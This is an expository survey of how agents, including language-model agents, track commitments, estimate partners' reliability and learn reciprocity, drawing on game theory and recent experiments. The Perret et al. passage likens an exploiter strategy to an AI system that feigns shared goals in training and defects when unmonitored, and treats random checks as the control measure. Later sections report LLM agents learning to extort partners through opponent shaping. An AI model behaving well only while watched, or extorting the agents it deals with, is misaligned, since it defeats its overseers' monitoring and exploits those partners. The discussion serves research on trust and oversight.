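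K's apology created a second commitment, to name everyone who saw the prices. A may want those names before K takes on any more confidential work, but a plain conditional commitment doesn't enforce the order. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) points out that a debtor can satisfy such a commitment by bringing about the consequent before the antecedent holds. It proposes writing the required order into the commitment, which makes the debtor liable for violating that order.

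The right action depends on whether A has released K from the lease, so any sufficient state must include that fact. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested how much this matters for language models that have made promises themselves. In a simulated workplace chat, an assistant promised a team member that it would do a task, such as book a room once the agenda was final, and someone later cancelled the request. By default, only the creditor (the person the assistant had made the promise to) or someone the creditor had named could release the assistant.

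Models made two opposite mistakes. The small model Qwen3.5-9B still kept its promise in 69% of runs after the creditor cancelled it directly. The larger Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague without authority cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Obedience explains only part of Qwen3.8-27B's result, since it also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

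Wei and colleagues then showed some models a record of the open promise and its creditor. This reduced wrongful cancellations, but three of the four models that had often ignored valid cancellations now ignored them more often. Gemma-4-12B's rate of ignoring them rose from 53% to 74%, because the record still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. A partial record of a relationship can therefore be worse than none. Adding a line about the cancellation lowered the rate to 32%.

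The models could also keep the record themselves. With a ledger of promises and their status, Gemma carried out only 4% of the promises it had been released from. But without a rule about who could cancel a promise, the models recorded 42% to 85% of unauthorised cancellations as valid. With both the ledger and a paragraph stating the rule, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the paragraph alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be chance. The chats were scripted and the assistant was always the debtor, but a creditor such as A needs the same entries to know what K owes.

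A ledger of commitments is less useful for the other two questions. It records that K broke its commitment to keep the prices secret, but not how likely K is to do so again. It also records K's promise of the names as a step towards repair, but whether the names would be enough depends on A.

### Graphs of relations

If K has passed the lease to another translator, its delivery to A depends on a commitment to which A isn't a party. A graph can represent this, with agents as points and relations as arrows, but what else it can represent depends on what the arrows mean. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) describes Advogato, a trust measure in which an arrow means complete trust. The calculation starts from a few highly trusted members and labels everyone else either trustworthy or not, so it can't represent someone who translates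 well but leaks information.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments as the arrows. When one agent delegates work to another, the two create a record of the outcome, the terms, the current status and each side's duties. The agent that accepts the work has to do it and report problems, while the agent that delegated it has to monitor progress, check the result and find a replacement if necessary. If K delegates the lease, K still owes it to A. The graph also records which commitments support others, so that when one ends, those that existed only to support it can end too.

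No agent sees the whole graph. A sees its own commitments with K, but learns about K's translator only if K reports a change that affects the lease. Nguyen and colleagues found that teams of language models using this mechanism scored up to 18.7 points higher on their tasks than teams that coordinated in other ways. That gain comes from the whole mechanism, including its message rules, so it doesn't measure the value of the graph alone. The graph gives A a fuller account of what is owed and who must act if K fails, but again no estimate of K's discretion.

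### A history in words

A language model can keep prose notes on K and read them before each decision. Debnath and colleagues tried a version of this in a pilot study about an invented professor and a prospective PhD student. After each of five conversations, a model judged the trust between the two and suggested how to improve it. A summary of its answer went into the next prompt, so the model had a running account of the relationship.

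In the fourth conversation, the student admitted missing a second deadline and not asking for help. GPT-4o's answer was that trust was strained but recoverable, and that the student should meet deadlines, send regular updates and change approach when stuck. This advice is more specific than any A could derive from an opinion. But the only standard for judging the answers was what the first author would have said, and in the first conversation GPT-4o wrongly reported that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach. Since summaries of earlier answers fed into later ones, an invented detail like this could become part of the relationship's history.

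Someone also has to decide what the notes should cover. To avoid guessing at anyone's inner state, a forum post, *Trust is Neither Scalar Nor a Snapshot*, proposes four things: who and what is visible, what strain they are under, who bears the burden, and a memory of how these change. For example, notes about a forum member could record where they post, how they respond to criticism, and whether they do their own reasoning or leave it to others.

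Strain could change A's decision about K. Suppose nobody asked K about the first three sets of prices, and K revealed the fourth when a supplier pressed it. K then failed the only time it was under pressure, so if the same supplier is likely to ask about the new contract, the three secrets K kept are weak evidence that it will keep quiet. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a similar idea from psychology, "strain test" situations, in which one team member can help another to its own disadvantage, and reports that such help strengthens trust.

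The post doesn't specify how to measure the four variables or how they combine. Its author conceded in a later reply that the proposal modelled how stable someone's behaviour is under strain and who tends to bear the burden, rather than trust in the ordinary sense. The author added that someone who is very likely to behave badly is predictable but not trusted. The concession seems right. A profile of K's conduct under pressure would help A predict what K will do about the next leak, but it contains no obligations, so A would still need a record of the lease.

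The answers to A's three questions compare as follows:

| What A stores | May K have the contract? | What does K still owe? | What would restore trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beta score | Yes, at 0.91 | No answer | More successes of any kind |
| Opinions on translating and discretion | No, at 0.63 | No answer | Seven more confidential jobs without a leak |
| A function over tasks | Probably yes, because the leak hardly counts | No answer | Successes at similar tasks |
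| Beliefs about types, including the apology | No, at 0.76 | No answer | Evidence that a leaky partner would be less likely to produce |
| Beliefs about ability and will | No, while A doubts K's discretion | No answer unless A adds commitments | Removing the cause of the leak |
| Commitments, alone or in a graph | Only whether K is in breach or busy | The lease and the names | Keeping the promises K made, though perhaps not enough |
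| A written history | A judgement, with no guarantee | Whatever the notes mention | Specific suggestions that A must check |

A could answer the first two questions using a few opinions and a ledger of commitments, which take little storage. The third is harder because A has to know why K leaked the prices and what would count as putting it right.

### One party's record and a state both share

Everything in the table could be A's private record, and K's may be different. Suppose A tells K on Tuesday not to worry about the lease for now. A means that a few days' delay is fine, but K takes it as a release from the commitment. K's ledger then lists the commitment as released, while A's still lists it as open. When A complains a week later, A records a violation and K records an unfair accusation. Both have updated correctly given what they believed. The same thing happened in the repeated game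 when A punished a defection that B didn't know about.

A and K share a state only if both have the same entry and each knows that the other has it. According to *Governing Governance* (2017), a social commitment gives the creditor an expectation, and the debtor knows that the creditor has it. K's private resolution to deliver the lease would not be a commitment to A in this sense. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) has an example in which two agents share a commitment and a third joins them. The logic treats this as a joint action by all three, even though the first two leave their own commitments unchanged. The result is a mutual commitment among the three.

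A and K also need a rule for changing the state. Without one, models in Wei and colleagues' experiment recorded releases in their ledgers that had been granted by people with no right to grant them. In Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism, each agreement has a version number, and a revision takes effect only when both parties accept the new version. Under that rule, A's remark on Tuesday would have changed nothing until A and K agreed on a new date.

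Messages can get lost, however. If K accepts a new date but its acceptance never arrives, K treats the change as in force and A doesn't. K could ask A to confirm that it received the acceptance, but the confirmation could get lost too. A ledger that both agents can read avoids this regress, as long as both know that it overrides their own notes. They would also need to agree on what counts as evidence, such as a delivery log, in case they disagree about whether the lease arrived.

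A should probably keep some of what it stores private. If K could see that A put its chance of success at 0.76 and required 0.8, K could try to raise the estimate itself, perhaps with a well-timed apology. A may also be considering a replacement for K and not want K to know. The shared record can therefore be fairly small, covering the lease, the promised names, their deadlines and who may change them. A can enter K's promise to name everyone who saw the prices there, but should keep its doubt about whether the list will be complete in its own record.

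## Learning whom to trust

In most of the examples so far, A already had a record of each partner. A real agent has to build that record while deciding whom to rely on, and those decisions affect what evidence it gets.

### Distrust that confirms itself

Suppose A offers newcomers the job with the $50 discount and the $120 late fee, which requires a score of about 0.71. A treats each newcomer as if it had already kept three promises, so newcomers start at 0.8. Newcomer F keeps 90% of its promises in the long run, so relying on it is worth an average of 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $120 = $33 a job. But F returns its first batch late. Its score falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and A goes back to the slower service. Because A can learn whether F keeps its promises only by giving it work, F's score stays at 0.67, and A gives up an average of $33 on every later batch.

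One in ten newcomers as reliable as F would stop getting work from A after the first job. Others would stop getting it a little later, for instance after breaking two of their first five promises, for a total of about 16%.

If A trusts a partner too much, experience will correct the mistake. If G keeps only 60% of its promises, A loses $18 a job on average, but each job adds evidence and G's score will eventually fall below 0.71. Experience doesn't correct excessive distrust, and A may not notice the problem because the partners it still uses mostly deliver. Giving newcomers a lower starting score would make this worse. With the plain beta score, every newcomer would start at 0.5, which is below 0.71, so A would never try any of them.

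### Changing partners and late rewards

Evidence also goes out of date. Chu and Huang (2026) give an example in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* A partner has a 70% chance of being good at a certain kind of job. Good partners succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. An agent can delegate the job, which shows whether the partner succeeded, or pay for a backup, which guarantees the result but shows nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability to good or weak with equal probability.

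If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The software change lowers this to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. A later job of the same kind then has a 0.735 chance of success. A failure loses 12 points, so delegating loses 3.18 on average, slightly less than the backup fee of 3.50. Without the software change, the same success would have reduced the average loss to 2.10. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the later one loses 5.88 on average, so the agent should use the backup.

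In this example, distrust fades too little as the evidence for it gets older. After a failure, further changes of the same kind would move the chance that the partner is good from 0.25 towards 0.5, where the chance of success is 0.6. The later job requires a 0.71 chance of success, so an agent that only waited would never delegate again.

Rewards and losses may also arrive long after the act of trust. Suppose an auditor discovers in June that B approved a forged invoice in January. A has relied on B hundreds of times since then and has probably counted each month without complaints as a success. Delay also makes trying a newcomer less attractive, because it requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Many programs that learn by trial and error discount future rewards. If a program multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each decision before it arrives, a reward 30 decisions away counts for about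 4% of its value.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

A could avoid some of these problems by checking its partners' work, but a partner that behaves well while A is checking may behave differently when A stops. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) model this problem in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. They measure trust by how far an agent reduces its monitoring, which an observer can see without knowing anything about the agent's internal states. They object to measuring trust by how much people cooperate, because this confuses trust with one of its effects.

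In their model, two players repeat a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, and a player has to pay to find out whether its partner's last move was cooperative. Three of the five strategies respond to the partner:

- Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it pays for a check every round.
- The trust-based cooperator starts like tit-for-tat. Once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates and checks in only a quarter of the rounds, at random. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good.
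- The exploiter cooperates until it has reached the same threshold, then always defects.

The other two strategies always cooperate and always defect.

An exploiter and an honest partner make exactly the same moves in the first three rounds, so a player can't tell them apart by watching those rounds. A higher threshold would make exploitation less profitable, but an exploiter that knew the threshold would still look honest until reaching it. The random checks are more informative because the exploiter doesn't know which rounds they will cover, so the checked rounds are a fair sample of the others.

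If each check deducts 0.25 points, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 points to monitoring over 50 rounds with an honest partner, while the trust-based cooperator loses about 3.7. An exploiter gets away with four defections on average before the trust-based cooperator catches it. If the cooperator checked only 4% of rounds, that number would rise to about 21.

Perret and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based cooperator was the most common strategy at intermediate monitoring costs, and adding the two trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every cost they studied. In the stag hunt, where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, these strategies raised cooperation only if players sometimes made mistakes. More frequent mistakes made the trust-based cooperator rarer and constant defection more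 common. But mistakes harm the trust-based cooperator less than they harm tit-for-tat, because the trust-based cooperator overlooks the mistakes it doesn't check, whereas two tit-for-tat players start retaliating after the first one. Cutting the checks to 4% of rounds raised cooperation in the stag hunt but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a partner is more rewarding.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once the developers stop watching closely. Their model supports trusting such a system only to the extent that random checks continue. It doesn't show how an agent could learn when to check less often, because the researchers fixed the threshold and the checking rate. It also includes no way to regain lost trust.

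### Three ways of learning at once

A has so far learned about its partners by a single rule. Allen, Kizilcec and Redish (2024), in *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing*, argue that people learn trust in at least three ways at once. They define trust as the step in decision-making that makes someone more likely to take a cooperative action that leaves them vulnerable. Neuroscientists commonly distinguish three systems that select actions, and Allen and colleagues infer that each produces its own form of trust:

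| System | What it stores | How it learns | What happens when things change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | A map of causes and effects, used to imagine what the other person will do | By picking out causal relationships | It can handle new situations if it can predict the consequences |
| Instinctual | Associations between social cues and belonging to a group | Through repeated signs of membership, such as shared meals or hardships | Trust follows the people, and a member can vouch for a newcomer |
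| Procedural | Practised sequences of actions and the situations that trigger them | Through repetition with good results | It has to relearn when team members change |

A surgeon who holds out a hand for an instrument without wondering whether the nurse will supply it has procedural trust. The surgeon can acquire this only by working with the nurse. Someone who learns that a partner would face legal penalties for cheating can gain deliberative trust at once, without any experience of that partner. Instinctual trust hardly responds to minor violations but may collapse suddenly once violations pass a threshold.

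Because the systems learn separately, they can disagree about the same person. Someone may trust a brother instinctively while predicting that he will cheat. The theory implies that these two attitudes conflict and cause anxiety rather than averaging out into moderate trust. A single score would lose this distinction, as would any rule that updated all three forms from the same evidence.

Allen and colleagues make four predictions. Each system should rely on a consistent network of brain areas. Judgements about group membership should activate the instinctual network, explicit reasoning about consequences should activate the deliberative network, and practised routines should activate the procedural network. The active network should predict a person's choice better than the situation does. It should also predict the details of that choice. For example, procedural trust should appear only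 in well-practised conditions.

Experiments with money games fit much of this account. Unfair treatment activates the anterior insula, part of the instinctual network, while explicitly recognizing that a partner has reciprocated in the past activates prefrontal areas. In a 2017 experiment by Hughes and colleagues, people could trust members of their own group with either prefrontal or ventral striatal activity, but they trusted outsiders only with time and with activity in the deliberative system.

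Allen and colleagues fitted the theory to existing experiments, which supports it less than a new test would. They also assign different parts of the ventral striatum to the deliberative and instinctual systems, so activity there doesn't clearly favour either. Their clearest evidence for the third prediction comes from moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five, not from studies of trust. There is particularly little evidence for procedural trust, since few experiments involve fast, practised teamwork.

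### How simplified predictions remove the reason to cooperate

Any system that learns from limited data has to simplify, usually by treating similar situations as the same. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) shows how this can destroy cooperation even when the system's predictions are accurate on average.

In his model, players in an endless line take turns. Each sees only whether the previous player cooperated, then decides whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses θ points, where θ is between 0 and 1. Each player gains 1 point if the next player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the next player's cooperation by at least θ.

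Suppose θ is 0.5, and players always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate half the time after defection. A player who cooperates raises the next player's chance of cooperating from 0.5 to 1, which is worth exactly what the player gives up by cooperating. Nobody gains by departing from this rule, so everyone can cooperate in every round.

Spiegler then supposes that players learn their predictions from past behaviour. They sort situations into categories and predict the average behaviour in each. The best sorting minimises the average squared prediction error plus a charge, c, for each category. This resembles the penalty that many machine-learning methods place on complicated models. Cooperation breaks down as follows:

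1. A player has to predict what the next player will do after cooperation and after defection. With a separate category for each, the player can see that cooperating makes a difference.
2. If both situations share one category, the prediction is the same whatever the player does. Cooperating still costs 0.5 but seems to gain nothing, so the player defects.
3. Keeping the categories separate reduces the prediction error by x(1 − x)θ², where x is the share of rounds in which players cooperate. Two categories are worth having only if this reduction is at least c.
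4. When cooperation is common, defection is rare, and predicting what follows it hardly improves average accuracy. If players cooperate 95% of the time, the reduction is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.012.
5. If c is 0.02, a single category is therefore better. Players adopt it, and they no longer have a reason to cooperate.

With these numbers, players can sustain cooperation in at most 91% of rounds. If c is above θ²/4, which is 0.0625 here, they can't sustain any. Lowering θ, so that cooperating takes a smaller sacrifice, may therefore end cooperation. At θ = 0.25, the limit on c falls to about 0.016, which is below its actual value of 0.02. When the sacrifice is smaller, a small difference in how the next player responds is enough to justify it, but the learning method is more likely to ignore a small difference.

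The problem gets worse if θ can take many values, because players then need more categories and each covers fewer cases. Spiegler proves, under a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium, that players generally can't sustain cooperation at m different values of θ if 2cm³ is greater than 1. When c is 0.001, they can sustain it at seven values at most, so if 100 values are equally likely, they cooperate in no more than 7% of cases.

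A summary of the past can predict behaviour well and still not be a sufficient state. A partner's response to defection rarely occurs, so predicting it correctly adds little to overall accuracy, but that response is the whole reason to cooperate. An agent that kept only the parts of its history with B that best predicted B's usual conduct could lose the information about how B responds to defection.

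Spiegler is cautious about applying this result to real machine learning. His model shows one way learning can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does. The players have unlimited data, so the charge c stands in for the risk of reading too much into a small sample. He shows that noise in the players' observations can play the same role in the simplest case. But the rule that sustains cooperation requires players to be exactly indifferent between actions, and players who learned from a finite sample would almost always strictly prefer one, whatever the previous player had done. The model therefore can't simply incorporate realistic data.

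### Whether language models learn from a track record

Language models can neglect a partner's history even when given it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question after seeing two peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The earlier answers weren't marked right or wrong, so the model had to judge them itself.

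The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by rewarding correct final answers. To test whether the models had learned to use the peers' history, they swapped the peers' roles in the last round, so that the peer with the good record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should then do much worse. When the peers also gave their reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding problems. When the peers gave only answers, it fell by 8 to 11 points. The models were mostly judging the current answers, but did so poorly. When both peers were wrong and gave only answers, Qwen's accuracy was 5.4% in maths and 12.2% in coding.

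Ignoring the record isn't necessarily a mistake if a model can check the reasoning itself. It becomes one when the model can't tell a sound argument from a plausible one. The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, which they call Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task in two. In the first stage the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second it sees that profile, the new question and the new answers, but not the original history. They also tried giving the model a separate reward for naming the reliable peer. The results for Qwen, with peers that gave only answers, were:

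| Training | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| One stage, with a reward for naming the reliable peer | 62.2% | 55.4% |
| Two stages, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, with a reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

The naming reward backfired in a single stage because the model could guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers. Hiding those answers in the first stage forced it to use the history.

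Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models, without training them, on harder questions with four peers. When three of the peers gave deliberately wrong answers, the method usually helped. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 90% to 100%, but the set had only 40 questions, so the difference was four answers. When the peers were simply models of different ability, the method helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

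A track record can mislead the models that use it. In the swapped test, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40% with the new method. The experiment also leaves out the difficulty that F faced, because the model sees every peer's past answers whether or not it relied on them, so it still gets evidence about peers it distrusts.

### From evidence to reliance

An agent that has learned how reliable its partner is must still decide how to use that knowledge. In Sarker and colleagues' negotiation game, agents often didn't use good trust scores. Chu and Huang measured this gap between knowledge and action more exactly. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers can calculate the best choice for each decision.

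Of the seven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, making all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios. Qwen3.8 27B did worst, at 56.5%. The errors did not come mainly from failing to notice evidence. Across 36 pairs of histories, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice as it should have, but it made the best available choice for both histories in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the cheapest option was an ordinary contract after the partner had succeeded and a contract with performance incentives after it had failed. Sonnet adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times, choosing the incentive contract after success and a still more expensive guaranteed one after failure.

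Models also paid for information they couldn't use. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to start work without testing the partner, but Sonnet paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs, so they would have been useless even if free.

Yet some of the same models passed up information they could have gained from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or use only one adviser's route. Reserving both had a slightly lower immediate cost (1.84 against 1.86) but revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Using one showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol always made the choice with the better long-term result, Sonnet did so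 once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Sonnet could recognise the value of information when it was explicitly labelled. Across seven tasks that each had two versions, it always bought a worthwhile audit in one version but never chose the more informative way of working in the other.

Giving the models exact probabilities about the partner's abilities didn't reliably help. With them, Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Sol's results show that a language model can make these decisions well, at least when the problem is fully specified. But each model attempted each scenario only once, and none had to discover the probabilities or keep track of a partner over more than three decisions.

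### What a learner needs

An agent that is to learn whom to trust from its own experience needs at least four things:

- It has to recognise a partner when they meet again. Suppose two checkers share one address, and one keeps 95% of its promises and the other 55%. A would see 75% and rely on both, earning $7.50 a job on average. If it could tell them apart, it would use only the first and earn $41.50 on each of that checker's jobs.
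- It needs memory across encounters that preserves how it got each piece of evidence. A hundred correct invoices mean less if B knew that A was checking them, and a success from before a software change means less afterwards.
- It needs a safe way to explore. A could offer F a small batch with a $5 discount and a $12 late fee. At F's score of 0.67, this trial costs 67 cents on average, while a full-sized job costs $6.67. If F delivers, its score rises to 0.714, just enough for full-sized jobs, and the trial is worth its cost if even one such job follows. Allen and colleagues call this pattern progressive risk-taking and find it in vampire bats deciding whether to share food. It fails against a partner that behaves well on small jobs in order to cheat on large ones.
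- It needs feedback on its reliance as well as on the outcome. Giving F the first job was a good decision with a bad result, and an agent that learned only from results would learn to avoid F. Chu and Huang's benchmark can separate the two because it scores each choice by its expected cost. Zhou and colleagues' reward for naming the reliable peer also provides such feedback, but only if someone already knows which peer is reliable. A would have to estimate this for itself, perhaps by occasionally giving work to partners it has rejected and comparing their results with those of the partners it still uses.

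## Learning to reciprocate

So far, A has learned about its partners mainly by estimating how reliable they are. But partners learn too, so B may check invoices more carefully if careful work has brought prompt payment in the past. An agent reciprocates if it answers cooperation with cooperation and penalizes defection. By reciprocating, A can improve B's conduct as well as predict it.

### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

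In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, against a partner like Grim, which retaliates permanently after one defection, cooperating earns at least as many points on average as defecting if there is at least an even chance of another round and the player values later points as much as present ones. The general condition uses a discount factor δ, which is how much a point in the next round counts relative to a point in this one. It multiplies the chance of another round by the relative value the player places on points in that round. If there is an 80% chance of another round and the player values a point in it at 90% of a point now, δ is 0.72.

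With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation pays if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to defect is bigger. If defecting against a cooperator earned a player 9 points, δ would have to be at least 6/8, or 0.75. But even very patient players may fail to cooperate, because constant defection is always a best reply to constant defection.

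Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, retaliates more mildly. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and 0 over two rounds, while steady cooperation earns 3 and 3. Steady cooperation is therefore the best reply to tit-for-tat only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which requires δ to be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, a player would do best by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 7.8 points in total, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation.

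In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played this game against one another. The first had 14 entries and the second 62, and tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It can't outscore its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner. It won by earning good scores with many partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. In a field of constant defectors it would have come last, since it loses the first round of every match. It also retaliates against accidental defections, which more forgiving strategies do less often.

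### Why independent learners end up defecting

People wrote the tournament programs, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds its own strategy by trial and error, shifting towards behaviour that brings more reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. A "naive" learner adjusts its probabilities to raise its own expected payoff, assuming that its partner's stay fixed. It can learn to cooperate with a partner that already plays tit-for-tat, but it ignores how its own strategy affects what a learning partner will learn.

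A simpler game with one number for each player shows the consequence. Suppose B cooperates with probability q in every round. A cooperates with probability p after B has cooperated and never after B has defected, so p measures how reliably A rewards cooperation. Over a long game their average payoffs are

- A: 1 + 4q − pq − pq²
- B: 1 − q + 4pq − pq²

If p and q both start at 0.5, B's payoff rises with q at a rate of 0.5, so B begins to cooperate more. A's payoff falls with p at a rate of 0.75, because A loses points by rewarding B and assumes that B will go on cooperating anyway. A therefore lowers p. Once p is below about a third, B gets more points by defecting, so B lowers q. Both end up defecting and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if p and q were 1.

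Experiments with larger systems show the same pattern. In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2, and pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several families this way. All of the models started out more cooperative than constant defectors in the prisoner's dilemma and became greedy with training. In a game about dividing items, they learned to bid the maximum for everything, even items the other player valued more.

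Independent learners can learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The proof assumes self-play, in which a learner plays against itself, but simulations without it also led to cooperation most of the time.

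### Taking the partner's learning into account

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has A choose the strategy that will do best after B has taken its next learning step. Let θA and θB be the two agents' strategies, and VA and VB their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇A stands for the rate of change as A's strategy changes, and ∇B for the rate of change as B's does. LOLA changes A's strategy in proportion to

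∇A VA + η (∇B VA)ᵀ ∇A∇B VB

The term ∇A VA is the naive learner's update, which measures only how A's strategy affects A's payoff while B stays the same. The rest covers A's influence on B's learning. ∇B VA is how much A would gain from a change in B's strategy, and ∇A∇B VB is how much a change in A's strategy would alter the direction in which B learns. Their product is what A gains by changing what B learns, scaled by η, the size of B's learning step. The superscript T indicates how to multiply the lists of numbers.

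In the small game, with p and q at 0.5, the naive part is −0.75. A's payoff rises by 3 for each unit increase in q, and each unit increase in p adds 3 to B's incentive to increase q. The added part is therefore 3 × 3 × η = 9η, which outweighs the naive part if η is above 0.083. A LOLA agent would then reward cooperation more, even though a naive agent would reward it less.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round over 50 training runs, close to full cooperation. The chance that they learned a strategy consistent with tit-for-tat was 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. In a further test, an agent gained by switching from naive learning to LOLA whichever method its partner used:

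| Learner's payoff per round | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate its partner's strategy from behaviour instead of reading it directly.

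Agents rarely have direct access to a partner's strategy outside a laboratory. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. COLA tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes another successor to LOLA, stable opponent shaping, which combines LOLA with a method that has stronger convergence guarantees.

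### Extortion

An agent that can influence what its partner learns can use that influence to take more than an equal share. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines extortion strategies as those that fix the ratio of the players' gains above the payoff for mutual defection, at a value χ greater than 1:

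extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

With χ = 3, one extortionate strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the partner alone defected, 7/26 after the extorter alone defected, and never after mutual defection. The partner can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes. The extorter then gets 3.73 points a round and the partner 1.91. The partner's cooperation is stable, even though the extorter defects in 4 rounds out of 11.

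Extortion is less profitable against a partner that understands it. Such a partner can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve, which turns the interaction into an ultimatum game, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021). Tit-for-tat also blocks extortion because it keeps the two players' long-run scores equal. Under extortion, the scores can be equal only at 1, the payoff for mutual defection, so the extorter gains nothing. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when players take turns.

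In a laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, and the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that the participants may have had too little chance to learn that giving in to extortion was their best reply.

Learning agents may be easier to exploit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models, each a copy of Gemma 2 2B. Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and scored 1.00 each a round. The researchers then made one model a "shaper", which received a summary of several consecutive games and updated its strategy only after its partner had learned from each of them. The shaper ended with 3.96 a round and its partner with 0.10. The partner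 would have scored more by always defecting, so this was worse for it than the extortion that Press and Dyson described. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward, the same method led every pair to cooperate, and the partner scored 2.86.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why agents that learn to extort may end up cooperating. Their learning-aware agent sees a long series of games, during which the partner updates its strategy several times. The learning rule credits each act with its effect on both the current game and later ones.

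A naive partner learns from a batch of parallel games, say 100, so a single act contributes only about a hundredth of the update. But the update changes how the partner acts in all of the next 100 games. The rule therefore credits an act with the average reward from all the later games, gives reward from the rest of the current game only a hundredth of the weight, and adds up these small effects instead of averaging them. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't require knowing the partner's strategy or learning method.

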